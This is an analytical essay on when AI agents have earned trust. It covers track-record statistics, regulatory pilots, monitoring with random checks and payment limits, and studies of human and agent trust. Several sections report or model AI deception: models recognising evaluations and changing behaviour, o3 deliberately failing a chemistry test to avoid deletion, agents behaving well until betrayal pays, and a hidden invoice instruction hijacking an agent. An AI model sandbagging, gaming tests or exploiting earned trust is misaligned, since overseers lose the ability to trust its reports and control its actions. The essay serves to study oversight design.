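Doctronic's proposal to Utah cited a record from elsewhere, a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, co-written by its founders, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The company also told Fortune that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. Physicians in Utah who reviewed the AI's recommended renewals agreed with 91% of them. The two figures measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that the AI had become worse. But the urgent-care figure was a poor guide to what reviewers would think of the renewals, and Utah was right to require phase 1 despite the earlier record.

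A track record would be harder to dismiss if the new role closely matched the old one. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. If Doctronic completed all three phases in Utah without serious harm and then applied in Arizona with the same drugs and configuration, most of the Utah record would probably apply. Repeating the whole process would delay a useful service for little extra safety. A short local trial might be enough to check for differences in patients, pharmacies and medical records.

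Shajari's distinction between valid and applicable evidence helps here because it focuses on what differs between the two states. But somebody still has to decide how similar the states must be for the record in one to count in the other. Doctronic has an obvious interest in saying that its record applies everywhere, while a regulator who fears blame could find some difference in every application and keep the AI on probation indefinitely.

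The combined view works worst when the role's limit is set wrongly. Utah's original list included flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and a headache medicine containing butalbital, but the state later removed both. A physician quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also objects to the blood thinners on the list, because they can become dangerous if a patient has developed a stomach ulcer since the last prescription. Physicians were reviewing every renewal, so mistakes in the list were unlikely to hurt anyone, but a good record would have ended that review. Under the original rule, the entire list, including the heart drug, could have moved to phase 2 on the record of 250 patients renewing mainly allergy tablets and vitamin D.

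Counting each group separately helps, but less than one might expect. The agreement puts flecainide in the same class as amlodipine, a common drug for high blood pressure. If the groups follow the classes, an accurate record of 250 amlodipine renewals could have unlocked flecainide even if the AI had never handled a patient who took it.

So evidence from below a ceiling can't reliably show that the ceiling is wrong. Kiro's excessive permissions at Amazon were discovered only when the agent used them. Utah took the two drugs off the list while physicians were still approving every renewal, which is a much better time to find a mistake. The state has since approved a pilot with August AI, whose list of about 148 drugs is graded by risk. FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the pilot will start with the safer drugs. A company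 could treat its payment limit the same way. Before the accounts agent pays a $5,000 invoice alone, the bookkeeper should have reviewed a reasonable number of its payments near $5,000, and somebody other than the agent's supervisor should have asked whether the job needs a limit that high.

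## What a clean record does and does not show

The bookkeeper should decide how many payments near $5,000 to review first based on how much the company could lose from a mistake. Even if the agent has made no mistakes so far, its failure rate may be above zero, because an agent that gets one payment in a thousand wrong has about a 90% chance of getting its first hundred right.

Surgeons have the same problem when they report a series of keyhole operations without a death or even a complication. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) warned them that a disaster that hasn't happened yet can still happen, and recommended a simple formula for the highest rate of such events that remains plausible.

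### How many clean payments are enough

To derive the formula, let p be the chance that the agent gets any one payment wrong. If mistakes are unrelated, as in the earlier formula for a job of many steps, then

chance of n payments without a mistake = (1 − p)ⁿ.

The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The usual convention is to find the failure rate that would produce a clean run of this length only 5% of the time:

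(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

After 400 clean payments, the company can say with 95% confidence that the agent's failure rate is at most 0.75%. This means that an agent with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of making 400 payments without a failure, not that there is a 95% chance that the rate is that low.

Whether 0.75% is low enough depends on the size of the payment. Assume that a review costs $4 and catches every error, and that a wrong payment loses the whole sum. Skipping the review then saves money on average if

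failure rate < $4 ÷ size of payment.

| Size of payment | Failure rate must be below | Clean payments needed | Time at 400 payments a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 2% | About 150 | 11 days |
| $2,000 | 0.2% | About 1,500 | Under 4 months |
| $5,000 | 0.08% | About 3,700 | Over 9 months |
| $50,000 | 0.008% | About 37,400 | Nearly 8 years |

The last column is optimistic for large payments because it counts payments of every size. If large invoices are harder than small ones, only the large ones are good evidence of how well the agent handles that size. An office that receives ten invoices a month near $5,000 would need 31 years to collect 3,700 of them. Thirty clean payments near $5,000 would show only that the failure rate at that size is probably below 9.5%. Reviewing thirty is still worthwhile because it would probably expose a common fault, though it can't rule out a rare one.

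Real reviewers also miss some errors. If the bookkeeper catches only half, her review is worth half as much, and the company could stop reviewing $2,000 payments after about 750 clean ones.

There is a more basic objection to using the 95% bound for this decision. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people who adopt such bounds in order to be conservative can end up with worse decisions, and that they should start from everything they already know. A company comparing $4 with an average loss needs its best estimate of the failure rate, which is lower than the highest plausible one. Suppose its tests lead it to expect one failure in 100, and it gives those tests as much weight as 100 real payments. After n clean payments, a standard calculation gives

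expected failure rate = 1 ÷ (100 + n).

That falls below 0.2% after just over 400 payments, compared with about 1,500 under the stricter method. The company decides much sooner, but only because it trusted the tests, so its trust still rests partly on assumed accuracy. This seems reasonable for a $2,000 payment, which the company can afford to lose, but the stricter bound is safer for a payment that could ruin it.

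### The limits of testing

When a failure could kill people, the number of clean cases needed becomes impractically large. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers the requirement that critical systems in airliners have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so the requirement isn't excessive.

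They asked what an observer with no prior opinion could conclude from a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing. Their answer was

chance of running for a further time t without failure = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To have an even chance of a billion trouble-free hours, it would already need to have run for a billion, or about 114,000 years. A prior opinion that the program is reliable can shorten the wait, but nearly all the confidence then has to come from that opinion. For example, an observer who tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it will probably last a million must have more or less believed that at the start.

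Other evidence adds less than one might hope. A company might trust a new agent because the vendor's previous agents all did well. If all n earlier products succeeded, and the company had no prior opinion of the vendor, then

chance that the next product succeeds = (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

If a vendor's five previous products all succeeded, the estimated chance that the next one will succeed is 6/7, or about 86%. The estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini say nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software products. A vendor's good record and a long test without failures together give more confidence than either alone, but they conclude that the improvement is not dramatic.

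Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns too. In one set of tests on a military-style command and control system, total testing time by the 40th failure was about 22 times the average time between failures the system had reached. By the 130th failure, it was about 70 times the average reached by then. Frequent faults turn up first, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

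*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) rejects the common reading that their earlier work set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can show. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence that people can feasibly collect. For example, faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical. An accounts agent could process 37,400 imaginary invoices fairly quickly, but the company would then have to check whether the invoices were realistic and whether the program that marked the answers was right. The faults in SWE-bench Pro make this a serious concern.

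Their alternative is to design the surrounding system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. British guidelines for nuclear power told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, which leads designers to add separate safety mechanisms. A company can similarly require a second approval for a $50,000 payment, instead of waiting eight years for the agent to prove that it doesn't need one.

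### Payments that go wrong together

All these figures assume that each payment is independent evidence, which is rarely quite true. Suppose the agent pays invoices in batches of 50, with each batch from a single supplier. If it can read that supplier's format, it will probably get all 50 right, so the fiftieth success adds little evidence beyond the first.

Statisticians who design surveys have the same difficulty when they interview several people in one household. They measure the resemblance with a correlation, r, which is 0 if the results within a batch are unrelated and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. For batches of size m,

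number of independent payments the record is worth = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r).

With 1,500 payments in batches of 50 and a correlation of 0.2, the formula gives 1,500 ÷ 10.8, or about 139 independent payments. The highest plausible failure rate rises from 0.2% to about 2.1%, and the largest payment the company should leave unreviewed falls from $2,000 to about $190. The formula is only a rough guide, since statisticians developed it for the precision of averages, not for clean records. But it shows that a moderate correlation can remove more than nine-tenths of the evidence.

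The same 1,500 payments in batches of five would count as about 833 independent payments, so a few payments from each of many suppliers are better evidence than many payments from each of a few. A clean record gives no information about how correlated mistakes are, because it contains no mistakes. The company has to guess the correlation from its knowledge of the work, or from the mistakes the bookkeeper corrected when the agent was only drafting payments.

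Running many copies of an agent can make a clean record look stronger than it is. If fifty identical copies each make 30 clean payments in a week, the company has 1,500 clean payments but has seen only one week of work. The copies may never have handled the end of the tax year or a supplier that changed its invoice format. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so a $200 error repeated by all fifty overnight could cost $10,000 before anyone notices.

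Adding a different vendor's agent as a checker helps, but less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini discuss having separate teams write software to the same specification, in the hope that the versions will have different faults. In experiments, the combined versions were more reliable than a single version, but much less reliable than if they had failed independently. The teams sometimes made similar errors, and some inputs were hard for every team.

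For example, suppose that 2% of forged invoices are very good forgeries. Two agents each miss half of those and none of the others, so each misses 1% of all forgeries. Both miss a quarter of the very good ones, which is one forgery in 200. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same forgery only one time in 10,000. Adding the second agent therefore halves the number of missed forgeries, rather than cutting it by a factor of 100.

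### What an update does to an old record

When the vendor replaces the agent's model, the company has 1,500 clean payments by something that no longer exists. Throwing the whole record away would be too harsh if the update only changed the tone of the agent's emails, and keeping all of it would be reckless if the model is new. One simple compromise is to give the old payments a weight, w, between 0 and 1:

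clean payments that count = new payments + w × old payments.

With a weight of 0.1, the 1,500 old payments count as 150. By the earlier arithmetic, the largest payment the agent should make without review falls from $2,000 to about $200 on the day of the update. Getting back to $2,000 takes about 1,350 new clean payments, which is more than three months at 400 a month. If the vendor updates the model every three months, the agent never gets back to $2,000, even though it has made no mistakes.

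Choosing the weight is hard. The company could ask the vendor what changed, then give the new version the last 1,500 invoices and compare its decisions with the old ones. If they all match, a higher weight is reasonable, but this replay can't include the unusual invoice that arrives next month. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it makes the software. They add that a long run without trouble afterwards seems to be the only way to gain confidence in the repair. They would presumably set the weight very low for anything dangerous. The weighting method is also biased, because it can shorten a good record but never turn it into a bad one.

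Some agents change without any update from the vendor, by rewriting their own instructions or storing lessons in memory. Shajari argues that an agent should not keep its authority after such a change merely because its identity is the same. If the company took this to mean that an agent's record must start again after every stored lesson, an agent that learned something each day would never build up more than a day's record.

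A gradual discount works better. The company could reduce the weight of all past payments by 1% each working day. At 20 payments a day, the weighted count levels off at about 2,000, however long the agent works. That is enough for the agent to handle $2,000 payments but not $5,000 ones, which seems a reasonable limit for an agent that keeps changing.

### Agents that behave well until it matters

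The most serious weakness of a clean record is that the agent may treat an important payment differently from all the payments before it. Suppose a share π of agents is reliable and never fails. The rest pass each observed case with probability q. Out of 1,000 agents of which 900 are reliable, 900 + 100 × qⁿ will have a clean record after n cases, and 900 of those will deserve it. In general,

chance that an agent with n clean cases is reliable = π ÷ (π + (1 − π)qⁿ).

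With 90% reliable agents, the formula gives these results:

| How often unreliable agents pass a case | After 100 clean cases | After 400 | After 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96.1% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 90.9% | 93.1% | 97.6% |
| Always | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A record exposes everyday carelessness quickly but rare mistakes slowly. If unreliable agents pass every observed case, q is 1 and the company learns nothing from a clean record, whether it covers 1,500 payments or a million.

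An agent can pass every observed case and still be unreliable, even without any bad intent. It might handle all ordinary invoices perfectly but obey any instruction that a fraudster hides in the small print of one. Until somebody sends that invoice, it looks like a reliable agent. The formula also covers deliberate deception, which economists have studied for decades.

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled someone who must decide whether to trust an informant with unknown motives. The informant can't prove good motives with words alone, so becomes credible by repeatedly supplying accurate and valuable information. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, point out that an enemy therefore has an incentive to behave like a friend until betrayal is worth more than continued trust. A lie ends the informant's future influence, so it makes sense to save the lie for an occasion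 that justifies the loss. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarise the later research as showing that early trust-building typically comes before exploitation, which then destroys the trust.

Earned trust can reward a dishonest agent for waiting. If the company raises the agent's limit from $200 to $2,000 after 1,500 clean payments, a dishonest agent can learn from the rule how long to wait, then steal ten times as much.

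The argument doesn't require software to have ambitions of its own, because the motive could belong to an outsider who has tampered with the agent or to an employee of the vendor. The waiting period also has some value, since the company gets 1,500 correct payments whatever the reason for them. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, calls this the discipline effect, in which a bad adviser who cares about reputation gives less biased advice in the meantime.

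The main result of Morris's model is that even a good adviser may lie to avoid giving correct advice that a biased adviser would also give. Something similar could happen if a company retrained its agent to avoid anything that looked suspicious. When a genuine supplier changes banks, the agent should pay the new account, but a fraudulent agent would also pay new accounts. The retrained agent might refuse every such change. Its record would then be spotless, even though it had wrongly refused genuine suppliers and angered some of them.

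### The xz Utils back door

In March 2024, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered a hidden back door in new versions of xz Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. It would have let anyone with the right key run commands on affected machines remotely. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had added it after more than two years of useful work on the project. By then, the volunteer maintainer had gradually come to trust Jia Tan, who could publish new versions.

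In January 2024, Jia Tan's record gave good reasons for trust. But two years of contributions with no observed failures were consistent with both a helpful volunteer and a patient attacker. The record also doesn't show whether the attacker planned the back door from the beginning. The person behind the name might have changed their mind, or somebody else might have taken over the account.

Freund found the back door by investigating why logging in to a machine was taking about half a second longer than it should. He was looking at what the software did, so he didn't need to review Jia Tan's record or form an opinion about who had written it.

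### Bad names that cost little to discard

Jia Tan may never have been anybody's real name. If so, whoever used it could drop it after the discovery and lose only the work that had gone into building it. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what happens when people can change names this easily. One of their examples is a woman who joined an online support group for eating disorders and made up her troubles. After the members found her out, she repeated the deception in other groups.

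In their model, many players meet in random pairs, and each can cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each and two cheats get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1. Everyone can look up what a name has done before. If nobody can change names, full cooperation is possible, because players can cheat anyone who recently broke the rules and cooperate with everyone else, including newcomers. Full cooperation fails if players can change names freely, because a player can cheat, collect the 2 points and return as a newcomer.

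Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues", which means accepting bad treatment from established players for a while. Players then have a reason to protect the names they have, because starting again under a new one would mean going through that treatment again. Honest newcomers suffer too, but Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement can achieve substantially more cooperation if players occasionally make mistakes or a few are malicious. A harsher rule, under which everybody cheats for ever after a single offence, would in theory allow newcomers full trust, but one accidental offence would end all cooperation.

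An AI agent is very easy to rename. A vendor whose agent has done badly at a dozen companies can give it a new name and logo and sell it to a thirteenth. An empty record is therefore slight evidence against an agent, because some agents with empty records have bad ones under earlier names. This is a reason to put new agents on probation. In the model, newcomers pay the dues themselves, but during the accounts agent's probation the company pays for the bookkeeper's time, and the vendor may collect its fee from the first day. The company learns something about the agent this way, but the arrangement does little to discourage the vendor from renaming it. A vendor that received nothing until its agent passed would have more to lose by starting again.

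Friedman and Resnick consider charging newcomers an entry fee, but a fee excludes people who can't afford it. With AI agents, it would probably exclude some small vendors with good products. Friedman and Resnick prefer identifiers that each person can get only once in each setting, from a provider that enforces the limit without revealing who the person is. A registry could give each vendor one identifier for payment agents and attach every agent's failures to it. Somebody would still have to stop vendors from setting up new companies to get new identifiers.

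Their model also treats reputation as a motive for good conduct rather than a sign of underlying skill. That fits a vendor, which loses sales when its reputation suffers, but it fits the agent much less well. Jia Tan's case shows that even a person with a reason to protect a reputation may decide to give it up for something more valuable. Two years of unpaid work was a lot of effort for a newcomer, but access to a great many computers might have been worth it.

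### Telling a test from real work

An agent that behaves well only when someone is checking must be able to tell when it is being checked. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that some models can distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly (AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). Developers now discuss the problem in their system cards, which describe a new model's behaviour and risks.

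The IAPS policy brief *Evaluation Awareness* describes findings by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo found that leading models could reliably tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use, and that they sometimes behaved differently as a result. In 2025, Apollo and OpenAI gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test, along with a hidden note saying that models with high scores would be deleted. The model worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing result.

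The chemistry test is evidence that a model can do this, but not that it happens often. The researchers had planted an unusual incentive, and o3 is no longer a current model. The model also did worse under test than it could have, whereas a company that employs an accounts agent has to worry about one that does better under test than in its normal work. Still, a model could use the ability to recognise a test for either purpose.

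An accounts agent may know when its work is being checked, for example if its instructions say that a bookkeeper approves every payment. The 1,500 clean payments from that stage are then good evidence of how it behaves under review, but weaker evidence of how it will behave afterwards. A scheme that promotes agents from full review to none relies on such records to predict how they will behave without review.

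### Checks and limits

This problem affects every ground for trust, including roles and tests, so it isn't a good reason to prefer either of them to a record. A finance director with twenty clean years can empty the account in the twenty-first, and an AI agent in the same job lacks the pension that might stop her. Test results are probably more vulnerable than records, since an artificial test is usually easier to recognise than a real invoice.

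Unannounced checks make a record more informative. If the bookkeeper reads a random tenth of the payments before the money leaves, and the agent can't tell which ones, it can't behave well only on those. An agent that diverts twenty payments has about a 12% chance of escaping every check, while one that diverts a single payment has a 90% chance. Random checks therefore work much better against repeated theft than against a single large theft, so the company should check large payments more often than small ones, and check every payment above a certain size. It can also send the agent forged invoices, as long as they look real.

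Evidence from inside the model could help in cases that a track record doesn't cover. In the chemistry test, a bad score alone would have looked like ignorance, but the model had already found the right answers, which revealed the deception. Researchers can sometimes read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, or look for signs of deception in its internal activity. Neither method is dependable yet. Written reasoning, for example, may leave out what drove the decision. Most deployers also can't see inside the models they use, so they would have to rely on the developer's account.

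Limits on stakes work even when the company can't tell one kind of agent from another. In *Starting small to communicate*, Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020) analyse a relationship in which one side doesn't know how far the other's interests conflict with its own. They find that if the potential conflict is large, the stakes should start small and grow over time. But the stakes have to stop growing at some point, or an agent that is waiting for a large enough gain will eventually get it.

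A limit on each payment doesn't stop an agent from making many payments in a day. Suppose the bank also requires a person's approval before the agent can pay out more than $6,000 a day. In the worst row of the table, a tenth of agents are unreliable and no record will expose them. If an unreliable agent steals one day's limit before somebody stops it, the expected loss is a tenth of $6,000, or $600. Skipping twenty reviews a day saves $80, so the savings cover that loss after eight working days, ignoring ordinary mistakes. The company could sensibly let the agent work without knowing whether it is reliable, provided that somebody checks the account every evening. If nobody checks for a working week, the agent can take $30,000.

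## How people and AI agents extend trust in practice

A daily check of the account protects the company only as long as someone keeps doing it. How long the bookkeeper continues probably depends on how much she trusts the agent, and her trust may have little to do with the agent's record. It could come from the agent's job title or from a setting nobody thought to change. An AI agent that a company assigns to check another agent's work can face a similar choice.

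### The emergency guide robot

The best-known evidence that people can ignore a bad record comes from an experiment with a mock fire. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) ran the main experiment in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* with 26 people. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the set-up. The volunteers, mostly college students, didn't know what the study was about. A brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led them to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. Some of them saw the robot, steered by a hidden researcher, go into the wrong room and circle twice before it found the right one.

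The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Participants who opened the door saw the robot, now lit in red, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. They could instead have left through the doorway they had entered by, which had exit signs. All 26 followed the robot, including the half who had watched it perform poorly a few minutes earlier.

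Robinette and colleagues also tried other kinds of failure, which brought the total to 42 volunteers. For several people, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter told them it had broken down. In another variation, it pointed during the emergency to a dark room with no visible exit. Participants then began to question the robot, but most still didn't leave the way they had come in.

The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure for people under time pressure. That would make the result a case of role-based trust, but other explanations fit too. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes. *The Development of Overtrust*, a study from 2021, suggests that a feeling of real danger may increase trust, perhaps because people in danger are glad to hand over responsibility. Participants may also have reasoned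 that a robot built for fires could be good at finding exits even if it was bad at finding meeting rooms. Or they may have guessed that a university wouldn't put them in danger. In that case, they had nothing to lose by following the robot, so they weren't trusting it in the sense used here.

The experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no unlabelled robot for comparison. It varied the robot's record but not its role, so it shows that a poor record made no visible difference, but not that the words on the robot's side were the reason. The sample was also small. If all 13 people who saw the robot fail went on to follow it, up to about 21% of people in general might still refuse, by the same calculation that applies to a clean run of payments.

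A later experiment, *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), also found that people usually follow such robots. Researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning, and a robot offered to lead people to an exit that was farther away and less familiar. About 95% of the 112 participants followed it. The experiment compared two robot designs and different group sizes, including people on their own, but it did not test whether a robot's earlier failure makes people less likely to follow it.

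### How trust changes with use

A mock fire lasts a few minutes, but the bookkeeper will work with the agent for months. Glikson and Woolley (2020) reviewed research on how people's trust in AI develops. According to Electronics360, an engineering news site, they searched for articles from 1999 to 2019 and focused on 150 of them. They found that trust in robots tends to start low and rise with experience, much as it does between people. Trust in AI without a body, such as a chatbot or a program inside another product, tends to start high and fall.

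An accounts agent has no body, so on this evidence the company should worry more about too much trust on the first day than too little. The later decline in trust could be a response to the agent's record, if people expect software to make no mistakes and then see it make some. But Glikson and Woolley warn that the research relied too heavily on short experiments with few people, and that trust probably develops differently over longer periods with more at stake. The studies also measured trust in different ways, and all of them predate agents that can pay invoices or rewrite programs.

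More recent experiments have also found that experience changes trust, as Yin and colleagues did in 2019. In *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping*, a 2025 study, people rated their trust in a wearable robot that helps them grasp objects. The average rating rose from 69% before they put the robot on to 86% after they first used it, and every participant's rating went up. When the robot began to make errors, trust fell significantly, although people recovered from most of the errors without dropping anything. A rating is easy to change, though, and someone might rate a robot lower but keep using it as before. Experience may also make little difference without feedback, as Jones and colleagues found with chat assistants.

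Some labels affect trust less than one might expect. In *Trust Toward Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, Oksanen, Savela and colleagues (2020) had 1,077 people in the United States play an online trust game, in which a player decides how much money to give a partner who may not return it. Describing the partner as an AI or a robot didn't change how much people trusted it. Partners called "jdrx894" received more trust than partners called "Michael", so companies that give their agents human names may not make them seem more dependable. But "robot" isn't a job title, so the experiment offers little evidence about whether people would trust an AI more if it were called a finance director.

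### What Claude Code users let the agent do

The largest body of evidence about what people do with a working agent comes from Anthropic, which sells the agent. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people use Claude Code, an agent for writing software. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could turn on full auto-approval, which let it edit files and run commands without asking. Turning this on is close to trust as defined here, because the agent acts unchecked and a bad command can destroy work.

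Among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions used full auto-approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's instruction and the agent's next stop. Anthropic says the rise in auto-approval suggests that trust accumulates steadily. It interprets both trends together to mean that experienced users stop approving every step and instead monitor the work, stepping in when something goes wrong.

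Earned trust would produce this pattern, but so would several other things, including the default setting. A user who would have preferred auto-approval from the start, but took fifty sessions to learn how to turn it on, looks in the data like someone whose trust grew. Anthropic acknowledges this.

Auto-approval may also rise with experience because the users who auto-approve are more likely to stay. Suppose that 1,000 people start using the agent, and 200 of them auto-approve everything from the first day while the other 800 never do. If 150 of the first group and 200 of the second are still using it at their 750th session, the auto-approval rate will have risen from 20% to 43% without anyone changing their mind. Something like this could easily have happened, because the people at the top of Anthropic's range were unusually heavy users. Anthropic published the figures on 18 February 2026,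 and they cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

The mix of users can affect Anthropic's averages. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January, then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic thinks the drop may be partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February.

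Users may also learn to give better instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and had a model rate how well each user seemed to understand the task. The agent typically took about five actions after an instruction from a novice and about twelve after one from an expert. An expert who lets the agent do more may be relying on her own ability to describe the work and spot mistakes, whatever she thinks of the agent's record. Novices are also presumably more likely to stop using the product, because when a session ran into trouble, they gave up without any code to show for it 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

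The rise in interruptions is also ambiguous. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one, but with auto-approval on, the main way to object is to interrupt. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more steering. Not all interruptions are signs of vigilance. In Anthropic's sample, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help.

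Users who approve every action by hand may not be checking what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, and suggests that many click through by reflex. For those users, switching to auto-approval changed less than it seems, because they had already stopped reading the requests.

That announcement also means later data will be a weaker measure of users' trust. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on several paid plans start in a mode where an automated check replaces the user's approval and blocks actions that look risky. A user who never opens the settings will therefore appear to trust the agent far more than they would have in February.

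Earned trust is probably still part of the explanation. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of times people stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But staff would also step in less because there was less to correct. A better test would be to follow the same users over time and check whether they went back to manual approval after the agent broke something. The published averages don't show this, and they measure how long someone has used the agent, not how well it has worked for them.

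People also sometimes watch agents less closely on harder work. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, some human involvement was apparent in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic's main explanation is that nobody can practically approve each of several hundred steps. If so, how much an agent does unchecked can depend on the length of the job, whatever the agent's role or track record.

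### AI agents that remember their teammates

Researchers can control an AI agent's experience much more tightly than a person's, because they can erase its memory. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, used this to measure how much agents trust each other. In her game, four agents must escape from a room by entering a four-part password. Each knows the answer to one puzzle, which gives one part. For the other parts, it can see which agents have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. In every round an agent has three options:

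- it can pass;
- it can pay one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solve it for itself;
- it can volunteer a password, which frees every surviving agent if it is right and kills the volunteer if it is wrong.

If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. An agent that escapes keeps its remaining coins, so not checking a teammate saves coins but risks death. Three of the agents ran on the model under test. The fourth, D, followed a script that set when it would answer wrongly.

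Some models check more than others by temperament, so Chen compared each model with a memoryless copy of itself, which reasoned normally within a game but carried nothing over to the next. These are the average numbers of checks per game:

| Model | No memory | With memory, D always right | Change | With memory, D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 |
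| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 |

The four more capable models checked far less once they could remember that their teammates had been reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. Chen calls the drop for GPT-5.4-mini significant in her main text but not in her appendix.

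Models resumed some of their checking after a partner failed. When D was right for three games and then wrong in two, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 2.51 checks a game instead of 1.33. Models came to trust a reliable partner within a few games, but after a failure most were still checking more at the end of eleven games than they did with a reliable partner. After D's single early failure, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at D, compared with 7% for its memoryless copy. The two Claude models still aimed only about a quarter of theirs at D, so they checked teammates that had never failed about as often as D.

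The timing of failures mattered as well as their number. When D failed in the first two games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at D. When D failed in the first and fifth games, the share was 24%, even though one of those failures was more recent. Chen treats this as a departure from simply counting the evidence. It may still be reasonable, because two failures in a row can mean something has broken, while two scattered ones may just be bad luck.

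Chen's interpretation of the results has a weakness, because her headline figures count all checks, not only those on D. By a rough calculation from her averages, about 6% of GPT-5.1's drop in checking came from checking D less, and the rest from checking its other teammates less. Those teammates had records too, so the drop could still reflect trust, but the models may partly have learned a routine that got everyone out quickly. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 fits that explanation, since the model checked just as often overall whether or not D failed early. But other models checked more after a failure, which a fixed routine would not explain.

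The samples are small, with five runs for each model when D was reliable and ten for each pattern of failures, and the puzzles were simple arithmetic. GPT-5.1 earned the most coins in every condition. Gemini 2.5 Flash earned the fewest, and 99% of its deaths came in rounds when nobody volunteered. Chen concludes that requiring agents to check as much as possible is not a safety policy. That is true in a game where somebody dies whenever the team hesitates, but delay does less harm in some other work, such as when an accounts agent waits until morning and pays an invoice late.

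Suppose a company appoints an AI reviewer because its bookkeeper has stopped reading the invoices. If the pattern holds outside the game, a capable reviewer that remembers 150 correct payments may, like the bookkeeper, check the next one less carefully. Clearing the reviewer's memory between payments would probably make it check more, but it could then no longer notice a pattern across several invoices.

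### AI agents with job titles

Chen's agents had letters for names and no job titles. In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents titles but no records. Two agents running on the same model discussed over twelve turns which of two pieces of writing was better. The first to speak was always called "General Public". The second had one of nine titles, which Choi and colleagues sorted by the kind of power they confer: formal office (Judge, Foreman, Management), personal respect (Supervisor, Leader, Mentor) and expertise (Specialist, Expert, Attorney). They measured how often the first agent's choice matched the one the titled agent had made after its first contribution.

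Agreement usually rose after the titled agent spoke. For GPT-4o, on a set of 80 pairs of texts, Choi and colleagues report an average rise by the fourth turn of 7.2 percentage points with expert titles and 2.8 with formal ones. The individual results in their table average 7.9 and 1.6. Either way, the gap is about four or five of the 80 pairs. For the other model, DeepSeek R1, the results in the table for the same set average a rise of 10.4 points with both kinds of title. The evidence is therefore uneven for Choi and colleagues' conclusion that expertise has more influence than office. The titles also had little to do with the task, since an attorney has no special knowledge of which chat reply is better written.

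Two agents that talk for long enough may agree more anyway, so Choi and colleagues ran a second experiment. They took conversations between two agents both labelled "General Public", changed only the second agent's label, and asked for the judgements again. With GPT-4o, the two agents' first choices on the 80 pairs matched 91% of the time when neither had a title, and between 54% and 74% of the time when the second agent had one.

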